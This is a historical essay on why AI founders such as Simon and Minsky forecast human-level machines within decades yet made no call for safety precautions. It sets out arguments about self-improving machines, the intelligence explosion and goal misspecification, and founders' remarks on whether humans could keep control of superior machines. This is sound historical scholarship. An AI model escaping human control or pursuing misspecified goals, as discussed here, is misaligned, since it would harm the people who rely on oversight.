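# Why AI founders who predicted human-level machines within a generation raised no alarm

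## What is the puzzle about the founders of artificial intelligence?

Artificial intelligence is the branch of computing that tries to make machines behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human. A small group of American researchers named the field in 1955 and wrote its first working programs at about the same time. Between 1957 and 1970 some of them, above all Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, predicted that machines would match the human intellect within a few decades. Neither they nor their colleagues campaigned for precautions. Many later readers find this hard to understand, since someone who expects machines to match human minds before he retires would seem to have reason to be at least a little nervous.

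### The founders and their programs

The writer Pamela McCorduck interviewed the early researchers for her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979). In her episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, recorded in 2019, she named four "founding fathers": Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. This report also counts Arthur Samuel as a founder because of one program, and uses "the founders" to mean these five.

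Simon and Newell, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, wanted to understand human thinking by simulating it. With the programmer Cliff Shaw they wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) credits it with proving most of the theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and with finding one proof much more elegant than the printed one. Newell and Simon brought a working program to the field's first workshop, at Dartmouth College in 1956. McCorduck recalled that everybody else came with ideas about how one might do this sort of thing.

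The Logic Theorist was a heuristic program, meaning that it searched for a proof by rules of thumb rather than by a procedure guaranteed to find one. Bostrom shows why trying every combination is impractical for long proofs. In a system with five axioms and one rule of inference, finding a five-line proof this way means checking 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, which a computer can easily do. A fifty-line proof requires checking 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which is beyond the fastest supercomputer. People find long proofs without searching like this, so a program that made progress by rules of thumb could look like the first piece of a theory of thinking. Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, extended the idea by comparing the present situation with the goal, picking an operation that would reduce the difference, and repeating. In principle it could work on a wide range of problems,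 provided that someone had stated them formally.

Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the first version of his checkers program in 1952, and by 1955 he had added a way for it to learn from play. Bostrom lists it as the first program that learned to play a game better than its creator, which is, at least in principle, more unsettling than proving theorems. Samuel later moved to Stanford. In *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project*, McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues (1969) asked the Pentagon's research agency for nearly two million dollars to fund eighteen months of work there, including a chemistry program.

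In 1955 Minsky was a Junior Fellow at Harvard who had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. He made his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the Rockefeller Archive Center names him as the founder of its AI laboratory. McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth in 1955. The Philanthropy Roundtable credits him with starting the MIT group in 1959 and the Stanford laboratory in 1962. His approach was mathematical, and he wanted a formal language in which a machine could make conjectures and refer to itself.

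It may seem odd that theorem proving and checkers could persuade anyone that the whole human intellect was within reach, but the young researchers of the 1950s and 60s believed that a few great principles lay under all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these in chess as easily as anywhere else. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck's description of this belief. If it is right, a good game-playing program already uses some of the principles behind all intelligent behaviour.

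Not all of the early researchers were equally confident. Muehlhauser points out that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no estimate of how fast the field would progress, and that researchers with doubts may have had less reason to write one down. The explicit forecasts came mainly from Simon and Minsky. McCorduck, a close friend of Simon's, called him "terrible about making these predictions" but also a sensible guy. The puzzle therefore applies most to Simon and Minsky, and less to Samuel, or to McCarthy, whose early expectations are mostly known at second hand.

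### The Dartmouth proposal

On 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring ten men together for two months the next summer. Their request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, is the field's founding document. The colleagues were Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the inventor of information theory. The meeting was shorter than planned, lasting six weeks according to Bostrom and five according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. McCarthy later had reservations about calling it the beginning of AI, and in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) he set out to explain to what extent it was.

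The Dartmouth proposal rests on the conjecture that learning and every other part of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made ..." This is a very strong claim about what is possible, since it covers all of intelligence, but it gives no date. Two other claims make the goal sound close. The four authors thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of the problems in a single summer. They also thought the main obstacle was their own inability to write programs that made full use of existing computers, rather than the machines' size or speed, and on that view nobody had to wait for better hardware. But Rochester wrote in his personal research plan that it was not clear "how many years or generations" it would take to get originality out of a machine.

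The 1955 Dartmouth proposal mentions self-improvement twice. The opening paragraph includes the aim of finding out how to make machines "improve themselves", and self-improvement is also the fifth of the seven research topics. Under that topic, the proposal says that a truly intelligent machine will probably "carry out activities which may best be described as self-improvement", and that some schemes for doing this exist and deserve study. It does not discuss how far a machine might get by improving itself, or whether the machine would stop at the level of its designers.

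The full text, including the four personal research plans, contains nothing about danger, precautions or who controls the result. A few passages come near the subject by accident. The worst outcome anyone in the document imagines is in Rochester's plan, where he considers a program that executes a random instruction once in every 10,000 steps. He expects chaos, after which the machine tries something forbidden or hits a stop instruction "and the experiment would be over". The word "hostile" occurs once, in Shannon's plan, to describe an environment that might be hard on the machine. Minsky's plan is perhaps the most interesting in hindsight. He wanted a machine that, given a criterion of success, would build an internal model of its surroundings and test solutions in it before acting. This is roughly the sort of machine that worries people today, and Minsky treats the criterion of success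 as something the experimenter simply supplies.

The proposal's silence about hazards means little by itself. The founders were requesting salaries and railway fares for a summer meeting, and a section on the hazards of success would have looked strange, particularly when no machine could yet do any of the things they proposed to study. The silence does rule out the possibility that they began with worries on record and later lost them. The proposal also included an item on self-improvement, so they had at least one of the ideas from which others would soon draw alarming conclusions.

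### Bostrom's charge

The best-known statement of the puzzle comes from the first chapter of Bostrom's book, which did much to make the dangers of advanced AI a respectable subject. Bostrom writes that the pioneers believed human-level AI was imminent, yet "mostly did not contemplate the possibility of greater-than-human AI". He adds that they gave "no lip service—let alone serious thought" to the safety or ethics of their work, which he finds astonishing even by the standards of the time, which he considers low. He offers a partial explanation, more of a joke than a theory, that imagining machines as intelligent as people had so exhausted the pioneers' "speculation muscle" that they could not go on to imagine smarter ones.

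The second complaint is probably easier to refute than the first. The first is qualified with "mostly", which is necessary because Minsky said in 1961, as Muehlhauser reports, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence within his own lifetime. The second says that the founders paid no lip service at all to the danger, so a single worried sentence from one founder would refute it. The puzzle would largely remain, though, because a person can mention a danger once and then go back to work, and we would still need to explain why nobody acted as if the danger mattered.

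Muehlhauser (2012) also provides some evidence for Bostrom's view. His survey chapter on machines that surpass people lists earlier writers who had discussed how likely such machines are and what they would bring. Minsky is the only one of the five founders on the list, and his entry is for 1984. The list is short, and Muehlhauser does not claim it is complete, so it shows little more than where a later specialist thought the serious discussion was.

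Some people worried about machines surpassing us before 1960, so the complaint about the founders is not just hindsight. Muehlhauser (2012) gives a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. It includes the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control, and the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1959 that machine design would become a runaway process once machines could do it. The reasoning was therefore available in English to people in neighbouring fields before most of the famous forecasts.

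### Why the two attitudes seem to conflict

In this report, a human-level machine is one that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Surveys cited by Bostrom use a similar test, a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A superhuman machine far exceeds people across that range. In 1965 Good called such a machine "ultraintelligent" and defined it as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity and an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. An alarm is a public statement that machines may act against human interests and that people need to take precautions beforehand. Mentioning the danger in print without calling for precautions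 does not count as an alarm.

With these terms the conflict fits into a short argument:

1. Human-level machines are near, a few decades off at most.
2. Superhuman machines would follow.
3. Superhuman machines might not serve human interests.
4. So precautions are urgent, and people need to start on them before the machines arrive.

Premise 1 is what the founders' forecasts appear to assert. Premise 2 can rest on Good's explosion, but a simpler argument also supports it. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book from 2014, includes the observation that a machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill would in practice be far better at many of them. The first machine to count as "human-level" would therefore already be superhuman at some skills. The premise can be disputed. A participant in the same discussion asked why engineers could not fix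 a machine's program in its circuits and deny it any radio link, so that it could not rewrite itself. That is a fair question, but anyone who proposes such a precaution has already granted that there is something to guard against.

Premise 3 requires no malice from the machine, which might serve its makers badly by faithfully pursuing a goal that differs from what they wanted. This failure is called goal misspecification. Bostrom gives a small real example involving programs that were not intelligent. On 6 May 2010, a large seller of stock-market futures used an algorithm that sold faster as trading volume rose, on the sensible assumption that high volume means plenty of buyers. High-speed trading programs began passing the same contracts back and forth, which drove up volume, and the algorithm sold faster even as real demand was running out. A trillion dollars of value briefly disappeared.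 Good had included this worry in his 1965 definition of the ultraintelligent machine, which he said would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument requires surprisingly little confidence. Premise 3 contains a "might", and Bostrom thinks an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even if everyone knew its probability to be fairly small. A founder who avoided the conclusion by denying a premise would therefore have had to be quite sure that the premise was false, and one would expect him to have given a reason somewhere. But a founder could also have avoided the conclusion by never thinking about one of the premises, in which case he needed no reason and may have left no text to find.

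People have explained the founders' calm in several ways, and most of them imply that the founders did not hold one of the argument's three premises. Perhaps they did not mean the forecasts literally, or journalists exaggerated them, in which case the founders never held premise 1. Perhaps, as Bostrom half-seriously suggests, they did not imagine machines beyond the human level, and so never considered premise 2. They may have rejected premise 3 because they trusted that a machine can only pursue the goals its programmers give it. Or they may have overlooked premise 3 because they simply assumed the results would be good; McCorduck recalled that for most people in the field, herself included, "more intelligence was like more virtue". The last explanation is that laboratories that depended on grants and public interest had reasons to make big promises and say little about risks. In that case,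 a founder could have accepted all three premises and the conclusion, but kept it to himself.

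## Did the founders mean their forecasts literally?

If the founders never expected human-level machines within a few decades, most of the puzzle disappears. Muehlhauser gives this idea some support. He read many early forecasts in their original context and concluded that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known ones. His doubts concern two famous quotations in particular, one that Simon wrote in 1960 and one that *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970. He still places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, so he is not claiming that the founders were cautious.

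A forecast can fail to be literal for several reasons. The speaker might be using words like "think" loosely, describing a hope, or leaving out the date, and sometimes a reporter got the words wrong. Doubt about one quotation is therefore little reason to doubt the others. There are few to check, since the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser studied includes only five made by the earliest AI scientists before 1971.

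### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to management problems such as production scheduling. Newell co-authored the talk, and in the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the two joked about the arrangement with a line from Genesis in which the voice is Jacob's and the hands are Esau's.

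Simon told his listeners that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, the kind that people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of what executives decide is different. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, to use his example, is looking for words. He thought that heuristic programs were about to let computers into this territory, and he made four predictions for the next ten years:

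1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs.

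The economics blog Conversable Economist, which reprints long extracts from the talk, omits the last few words of the fourth prediction. Its version ends at "qualitative statements", which makes the prediction almost empty, since a psychologist can put nearly any theory into qualitative statements. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

These look like literal predictions. They share a deadline, November 1967, and somebody other than Simon would decide whether at least the chess and music predictions had come true. The exception for tournament rules is perhaps the strongest evidence, because a speaker who only wanted to convey excitement about computers would hardly worry about eligibility. But none of the four is a prediction of a human-level machine. A machine could beat the world chess champion and do nothing else, as IBM's Deep Blue more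 or less did when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Extending the forecast from chess to the whole intellect also requires the founders' belief that the same few principles underlie both.

Simon made the general claim just after the four predictions. He said that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that their abilities would grow rapidly until "in a visible future" they could handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Unlike the four predictions, this claim had no specific deadline. Muehlhauser finds Simon's meaning unclear, though he thinks that next to the ten-year predictions the sentence sounds like a forecast for the next few decades. Simon also did not specify how well machines would handle these problems, so a machine that attempted everything people attempt, and did much of it badly, would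 arguably satisfy the claim.

Simon hedged a little. He warned that there were still very few successful heuristic programs, and he admitted that his assertions were very strong. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) reproduces his closing summary, in which he called the whole argument "my speculations" and then said that the way was open "to make the computer coextensive with the human mind". He was also speaking at a banquet, where speakers allow themselves some licence. Still, he and Newell published the talk in the society's journal early in 1958 with the predictions intact.

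The best evidence about what Simon and Newell meant comes from the argument that followed. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute where Newell also worked, sent the journal a letter of complaint, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*. In it he offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." More seriously, he thought it irresponsible to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without carefully stating what those words meant. Simon and Newell's *Reply* (1958) summed up his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and set out to comment on each charge. They could have answered that the disputed words were shorthand for something more modest. Instead, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein report, they answered that they "meant by them exactly what they mean when they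 denote behavior of humans".

Simon had another chance to back away in October 1964, when *Fortune* ran a long article on the field. Burck (1964) wrote in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Simon's forecast had only three years to go, "but he thinks it still is justified, and he sticks ..." The state of computer chess was reason enough to hesitate. According to the same article, no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice, and Samuel, who had written the best-known game-playing program, spoke of a championship chess program in terms of "when, if, and as" somebody constructed one. Perhaps Simon was only being stubborn, since he risked little by repeating himself. Stubbornness is hard to tell from belief, but in either case he was treating the forecast as a real prediction with a deadline.

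Simon was still defending it in 1998, when the computer scientist William Rapaport e-mailed him to ask for the source of the chess prediction. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon supplied the reference and said he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again in an equivalent position, for the same reasons, and added in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn". He did not explain in what sense the exercise had succeeded, and a message written forty years later is weak evidence of what he believed in 1957. But he did not claim that people had taken him too literally, which would have been the simplest excuse if it were true.

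### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1957 Simon put dates on his narrow predictions but not on his general claim. In 1960 he dated a general claim too, writing that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". That sentence is important evidence of whether he meant his forecasts literally. It comes from an essay for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's business school. The volume's editors had asked him to answer the question "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?"

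Writers often quote this sentence alone, and some give it the wrong year. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates it to 1965 and says Simon was "wrong of course". Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. The later date moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985, and may come from a reprint, since Muehlhauser's list of sources includes works by Simon from both years. More importantly, the clipped version omits the sentence's first word, "Technologically". Simon began the next sentence with "Economically", and the contrast between the two is the point of the paragraph.

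Simon's date was not unusual. In a paper from the same year, quoted by Muehlhauser, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider mentioned an Air Force study group that expected it to be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. Simon expected machines to do far more by the same date.

Simon's paragraph opens with comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. He expected firms to automate the tasks where machines had the greatest relative advantage and leave people the tasks where it was smallest. After the sentence about capability, he listed the work people would keep. They would do some manual work, operate machinery such as earth-moving equipment on rough ground, solve some problems no program covered, and provide some services where the customer wants to deal with a person.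 They would also spend somewhat less time on an organisation's daily work and somewhat more on maintaining the system that did it. He based all this on what he called "armchair analysis", which he said he had no time to report in detail.

Muehlhauser argues that in this setting it "isn't so clear" that Simon was talking about human-level machines, since Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many areas. Listing work that people will do can seem to contradict the claim that machines will be able to do any work. But the argument works only if having a comparative advantage means being better at something, which is not what the term means. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) explains the principle with two office workers. One is better than the other at both management and secretarial work, but if the stronger worker's lead is bigger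 in management, it may still make sense to give the weaker worker all the secretarial work.

For example, suppose a firm has one machine and one employee, each working eight hours a day. The firm needs 16 metres of trench dug every day over rough ground, and it wants to use the remaining time to process as many invoices as possible.

| | Invoices per hour | Metres of trench per hour |
|---|---|---|
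| Machine | 100 | 4 |
| Person | 5 | 2 |

The machine is twenty times as fast as the person at processing invoices and twice as fast at digging. If the machine digs the trench, it finishes in four hours and processes 400 invoices in the other four. The person processes 40 over the whole day, so the firm gets 440. If the person digs instead, the trench takes all eight hours, but the machine processes 800 invoices in that time. The firm therefore has the person dig, even though the machine digs faster.

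The person has a comparative advantage in digging, despite being slower at it, because they give up less invoice processing for each metre of trench. The machine digs a metre in a quarter of an hour, in which it could have processed 25 invoices. The person takes half an hour, in which they could have processed only two and a half.

Everything in Simon's paragraph is true of this firm. The machine can do any work that the person can do, but the person keeps a comparative advantage on rough ground and has a job. So the passage is compatible with machines that can do everything. Simon's wording also supports this reading. He described the tasks left to people as those in which machines have "relatively the least advantage", which most naturally means a small advantage rather than none. But if the firm could rent a second machine, it would keep the person on as a digger only while an hour of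 the person's time cost less than half an hour of machine time. Comparative advantage explains why people might still have work, but it does not guarantee them a wage they could live on.

A better reason for doubt is that Simon wrote "machines", in the plural. A collection of special-purpose devices might together do any work that a man can do without any one of them being a human-level machine. Langlois, who thinks the predictions in the 1960 essay have held up remarkably well, expects something like this. He argues that however good artificial intelligence becomes, it will still make economic sense to build machines that are "idiots-savants". He also quotes Simon's remark in the essay that man had kept his greatest comparative advantage partly in using his brain "as a flexible general-purpose problem-solving device". Taken alone, that looks like an admission that general intelligence would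 stay with people.

But in that passage Simon was describing conditions in 1960, after engines had replaced muscle and automatic equipment had taken over many simple repetitive tasks. He forecast that twenty years later people would keep only "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving". In 1964, Burck reported that Newell and Simon foresaw a day when a single program would let the machine do everything, or practically everything, that a man's brain can do, though they gave no date.

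The 1960 sentence therefore seems to be a literal claim about what machines would be able to do. Muehlhauser is right that it does not clearly predict a single machine with a person's full range of abilities, but the comparative-advantage passage does not cause that ambiguity. That passage limits how many jobs firms would give to machines, not how many jobs machines could do.

### Minsky's deadlines

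Minsky's forecasts are easier to interpret. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. He was describing machines that would exceed human intelligence in general, not only at checkers or algebra. He hedged the forecast with "may" and gave it a generous deadline, since he was only 33 at the time (he died in 2016).

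The 1964 *Fortune* article has a shorter deadline. Burck reported that Minsky had predicted that in thirty years the computer would "in many ways be smarter than men". The wording is Burck's and may not be Minsky's, and "in many ways" makes the claim weak, because computers in 1964 already beat people at arithmetic. Minsky's quoted words are about a more modest goal, a machine that could hold a reasonable conversation. He thought this might come in ten years, or in five if the researchers worked hard, but "if we loaf, we may never have it." Burck also reported Minsky's concession that the computer would meet the thirty-year forecast only after very smart men had worked very long hours.

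Minsky was predicting the result of work by his own laboratory and other people, on the assumption that they would do it. In one way this makes the forecast weaker, since it could fail even if he was right about machines. But he and his colleagues could help meet that condition and fully intended to work hard, so it gave him little reason to treat the outcome as remote.

Minsky made his firmest forecast on the second page of a book published in 1967. He was convinced, he wrote, that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". These were his own words rather than a reporter's account, and this time he didn't say "may". "Few" and "substantially" allow some exceptions, but not many more than "roughly" allows in the definition of a human-level machine. If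 a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline falls between 1992 and 1997. The thirty years forecast in 1964 would have ended in 1994, within that range. His forecasts over these six years are consistent with one another, and he became more confident over that time.

### McCarthy and Samuel

The evidence for McCarthy's early forecast is secondhand. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had set up his Stanford project in 1963 with the "then-plausible" goal of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Moravec was writing 25 years later, and he reported a goal rather than a forecast. People who start laboratories often set goals that they would not bet on reaching. The phrase "then-plausible" suggests that others thought the goal achievable, but it doesn't show what odds McCarthy would have given.

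By 1977 McCarthy was giving a range of "five to 500 years", which is so wide that it was hardly a forecast. He told a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, and that it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. According to a 1978 article, he gave the same range for domestic robots, so it may have been a stock answer for journalists. Muehlhauser could find no use of the line before 1977, but McCarthy may still have been this uncertain all along. Muehlhauser also cites a report that in 2006 McCarthy attributed the Dartmouth workshop's disappointing results to AI being harder than the founders had thought. Muehlhauser reasonably guesses that in the early years McCarthy expected much the same as Simon and Minsky.

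Samuel's forecasts were of a different kind. In Burck's account, he thought that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss tasks and problems with computers almost as they did with other employees. He also expected programs that would instruct one machine to design and build a more powerful one, once people understood how to show it the way. But he put the chance of anyone building a reasonable copy of the human brain at about the chance that every American would have a coronary on the same night. He was not quite denying that a human-level machine was near, since one might be built without copying the brain, but he does not belong among the founders who predicted one.

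### The *Life* quotation

The most frightening-sounding forecast is also the least reliable. It appears in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* article of 20 November 1970 about a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself at fantastic speed, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

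Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser cites Daniel Crevier's history of the field, which reports that Minsky vehemently denied the statement on seeing it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. He also cites McCorduck's history, which describes a long rebuttal in which Minsky denied quotations attributed to him. Muehlhauser did not know in 2016 whether anybody still had a copy of the denial, so we know its contents only at second hand. In an interview published in a 1997 book, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and said that at the time he had believed in "realism", meaning McCarthy's view that with really hard work an intelligent system would arrive in four to four hundred years. But the earliest endorsement of that view by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981, so Minsky may well have been projecting a later opinion back onto 1970.

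The article's errors support him better than his memory does. Darrach spelled the robot's name "Shaky", where the laboratory wrote "Shakey", and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that with the right equipment and instructions the robot could travel about the moon for months without direction from earth, but according to Crevier it could barely negotiate straight corridors.

Darrach's opening scene is a more serious problem. He described following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour and watching it find a platform, push a ramp up to it, climb the ramp and knock a block off the top. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of the project, said that his group was switching computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. If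 Raphael was right, Darrach made up an event he claimed to have witnessed, and there is no reason to think he was more careful about what people said.

The dates do not fit Minsky's other forecasts either. In 1967 he wrote of a generation, which points to the 1990s, while three to eight years from 1970 means 1973 to 1978. He would have had to cut his estimate by at least two-thirds in three years. On Muehlhauser's reading of the histories, most AI researchers were starting to realise how hard the problem was at about that time.

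There are some reasons to doubt Minsky's denial. He had an obvious motive to disown a remark that made him look foolish to his colleagues. Raphael knew firsthand what had happened with the robot in California, but he may not have heard what Minsky told a journalist about machines in general. The remark was also consistent with Minsky's earlier statements, since he had been saying since 1961 that machines might surpass us. And he liked to provoke people. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) recalls that when he was preparing to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to exploit Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances". The associate advised him to ask Minsky whether he meant what he said, and "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it."

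That anecdote makes a middle version quite plausible, in which Minsky said something similar to get a reaction and Darrach reported it as a prophecy. Minsky's denial would then be less than candid, but he still would not have believed the forecast of three to eight years. Whichever version is true, we cannot tell from the quotation what Minsky expected in 1970. Nor can we tell what other researchers expected from Darrach's report that they commonly said "give us 15 years". He did not name them, and in a poll of computer scientists two years later only 27 per cent expected adult human-level systems within twenty years. Darrach also quoted Minsky several times on the danger of machines getting out of control, and those quotations are no more reliable than the one about three to eight years.

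### Which forecasts can bear weight

| Forecast | Deadline | Attribution | How to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess, a theorem, music, psychology | 1967 | Their own published text | Literal, but narrow |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: "visible future" | None | Their own published text | Sincere, with no date |
| Simon, 1960: "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | His own essay | Literal about capability, unclear about a single machine |
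| Minsky, 1961: machines "may surpass us" | His lifetime | His own words | Literal, but only a possibility |
| McCarthy, 1963: a fully intelligent machine | 1973 | Moravec, 25 years later | A reported goal, unreliable as a forecast |
| Minsky, 1964: smarter "in many ways" | 1994 | Burck's paraphrase | Vague, and conditional on hard work |
| Minsky, 1967: "few compartments of intellect" | Mid-1990s | His own book | Literal and confident |
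| Minsky, 1970: average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Darrach, denied by Minsky | Unusable |
| McCarthy, 1977: "five to 500 years" | 1982–2477 | A press quotation | A confession of ignorance |

If the founders did not mean their forecasts literally, that might explain McCarthy's calm, but Samuel's needs no such explanation. It does not explain the calm of Simon and Minsky, which most needs explaining. Even on its weakest reading, Simon's 1960 sentence predicts that machines will be able to do all human work by 1980. Minsky's 1967 forecast amounts to predicting a human-level machine, though it doesn't use that term, and it is still evidence of his view even if Darrach invented the whole *Life* quotation.

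The hedges do not explain much of the founders' lack of alarm, since a founder who said that machines might surpass us within his lifetime had already accepted enough to justify precautions. He had also looked past the human level, which Bostrom suspected the pioneers were unable to do. Simon did so too, at least in part. In 1964 Burck found him looking forward to computers that would easily handle "countless problems too ill structured for men to solve".

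## Did they say nothing about the danger?

By 1973, Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy had all written that they expected machines to outdo people intellectually. In 1966, Minsky asked in a popular magazine whether we could keep control of such machines. So the founders did write about the danger, but only briefly, and they hardly ever suggested that anybody should do something about it.

### Noticing and warning

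A founder who mentioned the danger but did not call for precautions had noticed it without warning anyone. The same is true of an engineer who remarks that a dam might fail one day, then goes back to designing the next one without asking the town downstream to prepare.

Calling for precautions takes more conviction than mentioning a danger. People can mention a danger in passing even if they think it is remote or expect someone else to deal with it. To call for precautions, a founder would have had to think the danger likely enough to justify some effort now, and he would have invited the reply that he should begin with his own laboratory. A remark about danger therefore shows that the idea had occurred to him, but not how seriously he took it. His later actions are usually better evidence, though a person who does nothing may think it is too early to act.

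### The end of the 1957 talk

Simon's banquet talk is famous for its ten-year predictions, but its ending is more relevant to danger. By later accounts, Simon looked ahead to machines that would surpass the human intellect and hoped that people would learn where they wanted to go before that happened. Newell was the talk's co-author.

This is a mild remark about danger. Simon seems to have worried that people would acquire enormous powers before deciding what to do with them. That worry is about human purposes and would apply even if the machines did exactly as they were told. He did want people to decide first, which is mainly what distinguishes a precaution from a repair. But he expressed this only as a hope, without suggesting anything for anyone to do.

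The two men had chances to return to the subject, but their exchange with Bellman dealt largely with wording, and Simon's 1960 essay was about jobs.

Simon was willing to discuss the social effects of computers. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), a history of the field's early debates about its own responsibilities, mentions that he and Minsky both contributed to a 1964 volume on the impact of computing on society. Simon had said in 1957 that computers would outstrip us, but he does not seem to have treated that prospect as an urgent part of their effect on society.

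### Minsky on keeping control

In 1961 Minsky published *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a long survey written for a journal's guest editor who wanted someone to draw the field's scattered efforts together. In it he considered whether the results so far justified "deep concern". He believed they did, because the coming era might be strongly influenced, and perhaps even "dominated", by intelligent machines. He then said that guessing about the future was not his purpose, and went on to the technical problems he had been asked to describe.

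By "dominated", Minsky may have meant only that machines would have great influence, as railways did in much of the nineteenth century, and not that they would take control. "Deep concern" is stronger, and it is odd that he told readers such concern was justified and then changed the subject. This is partly excusable because the editor had asked him for a survey of the state of the art rather than a prediction. Still, he named no particular danger and proposed no precaution.

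Minsky was much more explicit five years later, in his article "Artificial Intelligence" in the September 1966 issue of *Scientific American*. The magazine reprinted part of it in 2016 as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, which includes his account of how machines might get beyond us. He wrote that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and could recognise an improvement. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not do this. Given a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as another problem to solve. The programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough" and could only improve programs much simpler than themselves. But once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

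This is close to the intelligence explosion that Good had described the year before. The Dartmouth proposal did not discuss where self-improvement might lead, but Minsky raised the question eleven years later. Later writers report that, in a part of the article that the reprint omits, he also dismissed the idea that machines would stop at our level.

The reprinted extract ends with the question of control. "Whether or not we could retain some sort of control of the machines", Minsky wrote, the presence on earth of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change our activities and aspirations. He added "assuming that we would want to", as if keeping control might not be desirable. His half-sentence about control is the clearest statement of the danger that any of the founders published in these years. He left the question open because his main point was that life would change completely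 either way. He gave no odds on our losing control and proposed no way to reduce the risk.

Fifty years later, the magazine described the article as "a veiled warning." "Veiled" seems fair. A reader in 1966 could certainly have finished the article worried, and Minsky may have intended that. But a warning normally calls for action, even if it doesn't specify what action, and a worried reader of this article could only have waited to see what happened.

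Minsky's "within a generation" forecast followed in 1967, so within two years he had told the public that human-level machines were coming soon, that they would rapidly improve themselves, and that we might not be able to control them. Those are roughly the three premises of the argument for precautions, but he did not conclude that precautions were needed.

The disputed *Life* article of 1970 adds little to this. Darrach quoted Minsky as fearing that man's limited mind "may not be able to control such immense mentalities", and as joking that the machines might keep us as pets. Even if Darrach invented both remarks, Minsky raised the question about control in his own published work. If they are genuine, Minsky was more colourful in conversation than in print, but he still wasn't asking anyone to take precautions.

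### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers and including McCarthy, met for five days at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who had become the leading figure in AI at Edinburgh, had spent almost two years arranging the meeting with the Rockefeller Foundation. He was a close colleague of the five founders. The readings he chose included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine.

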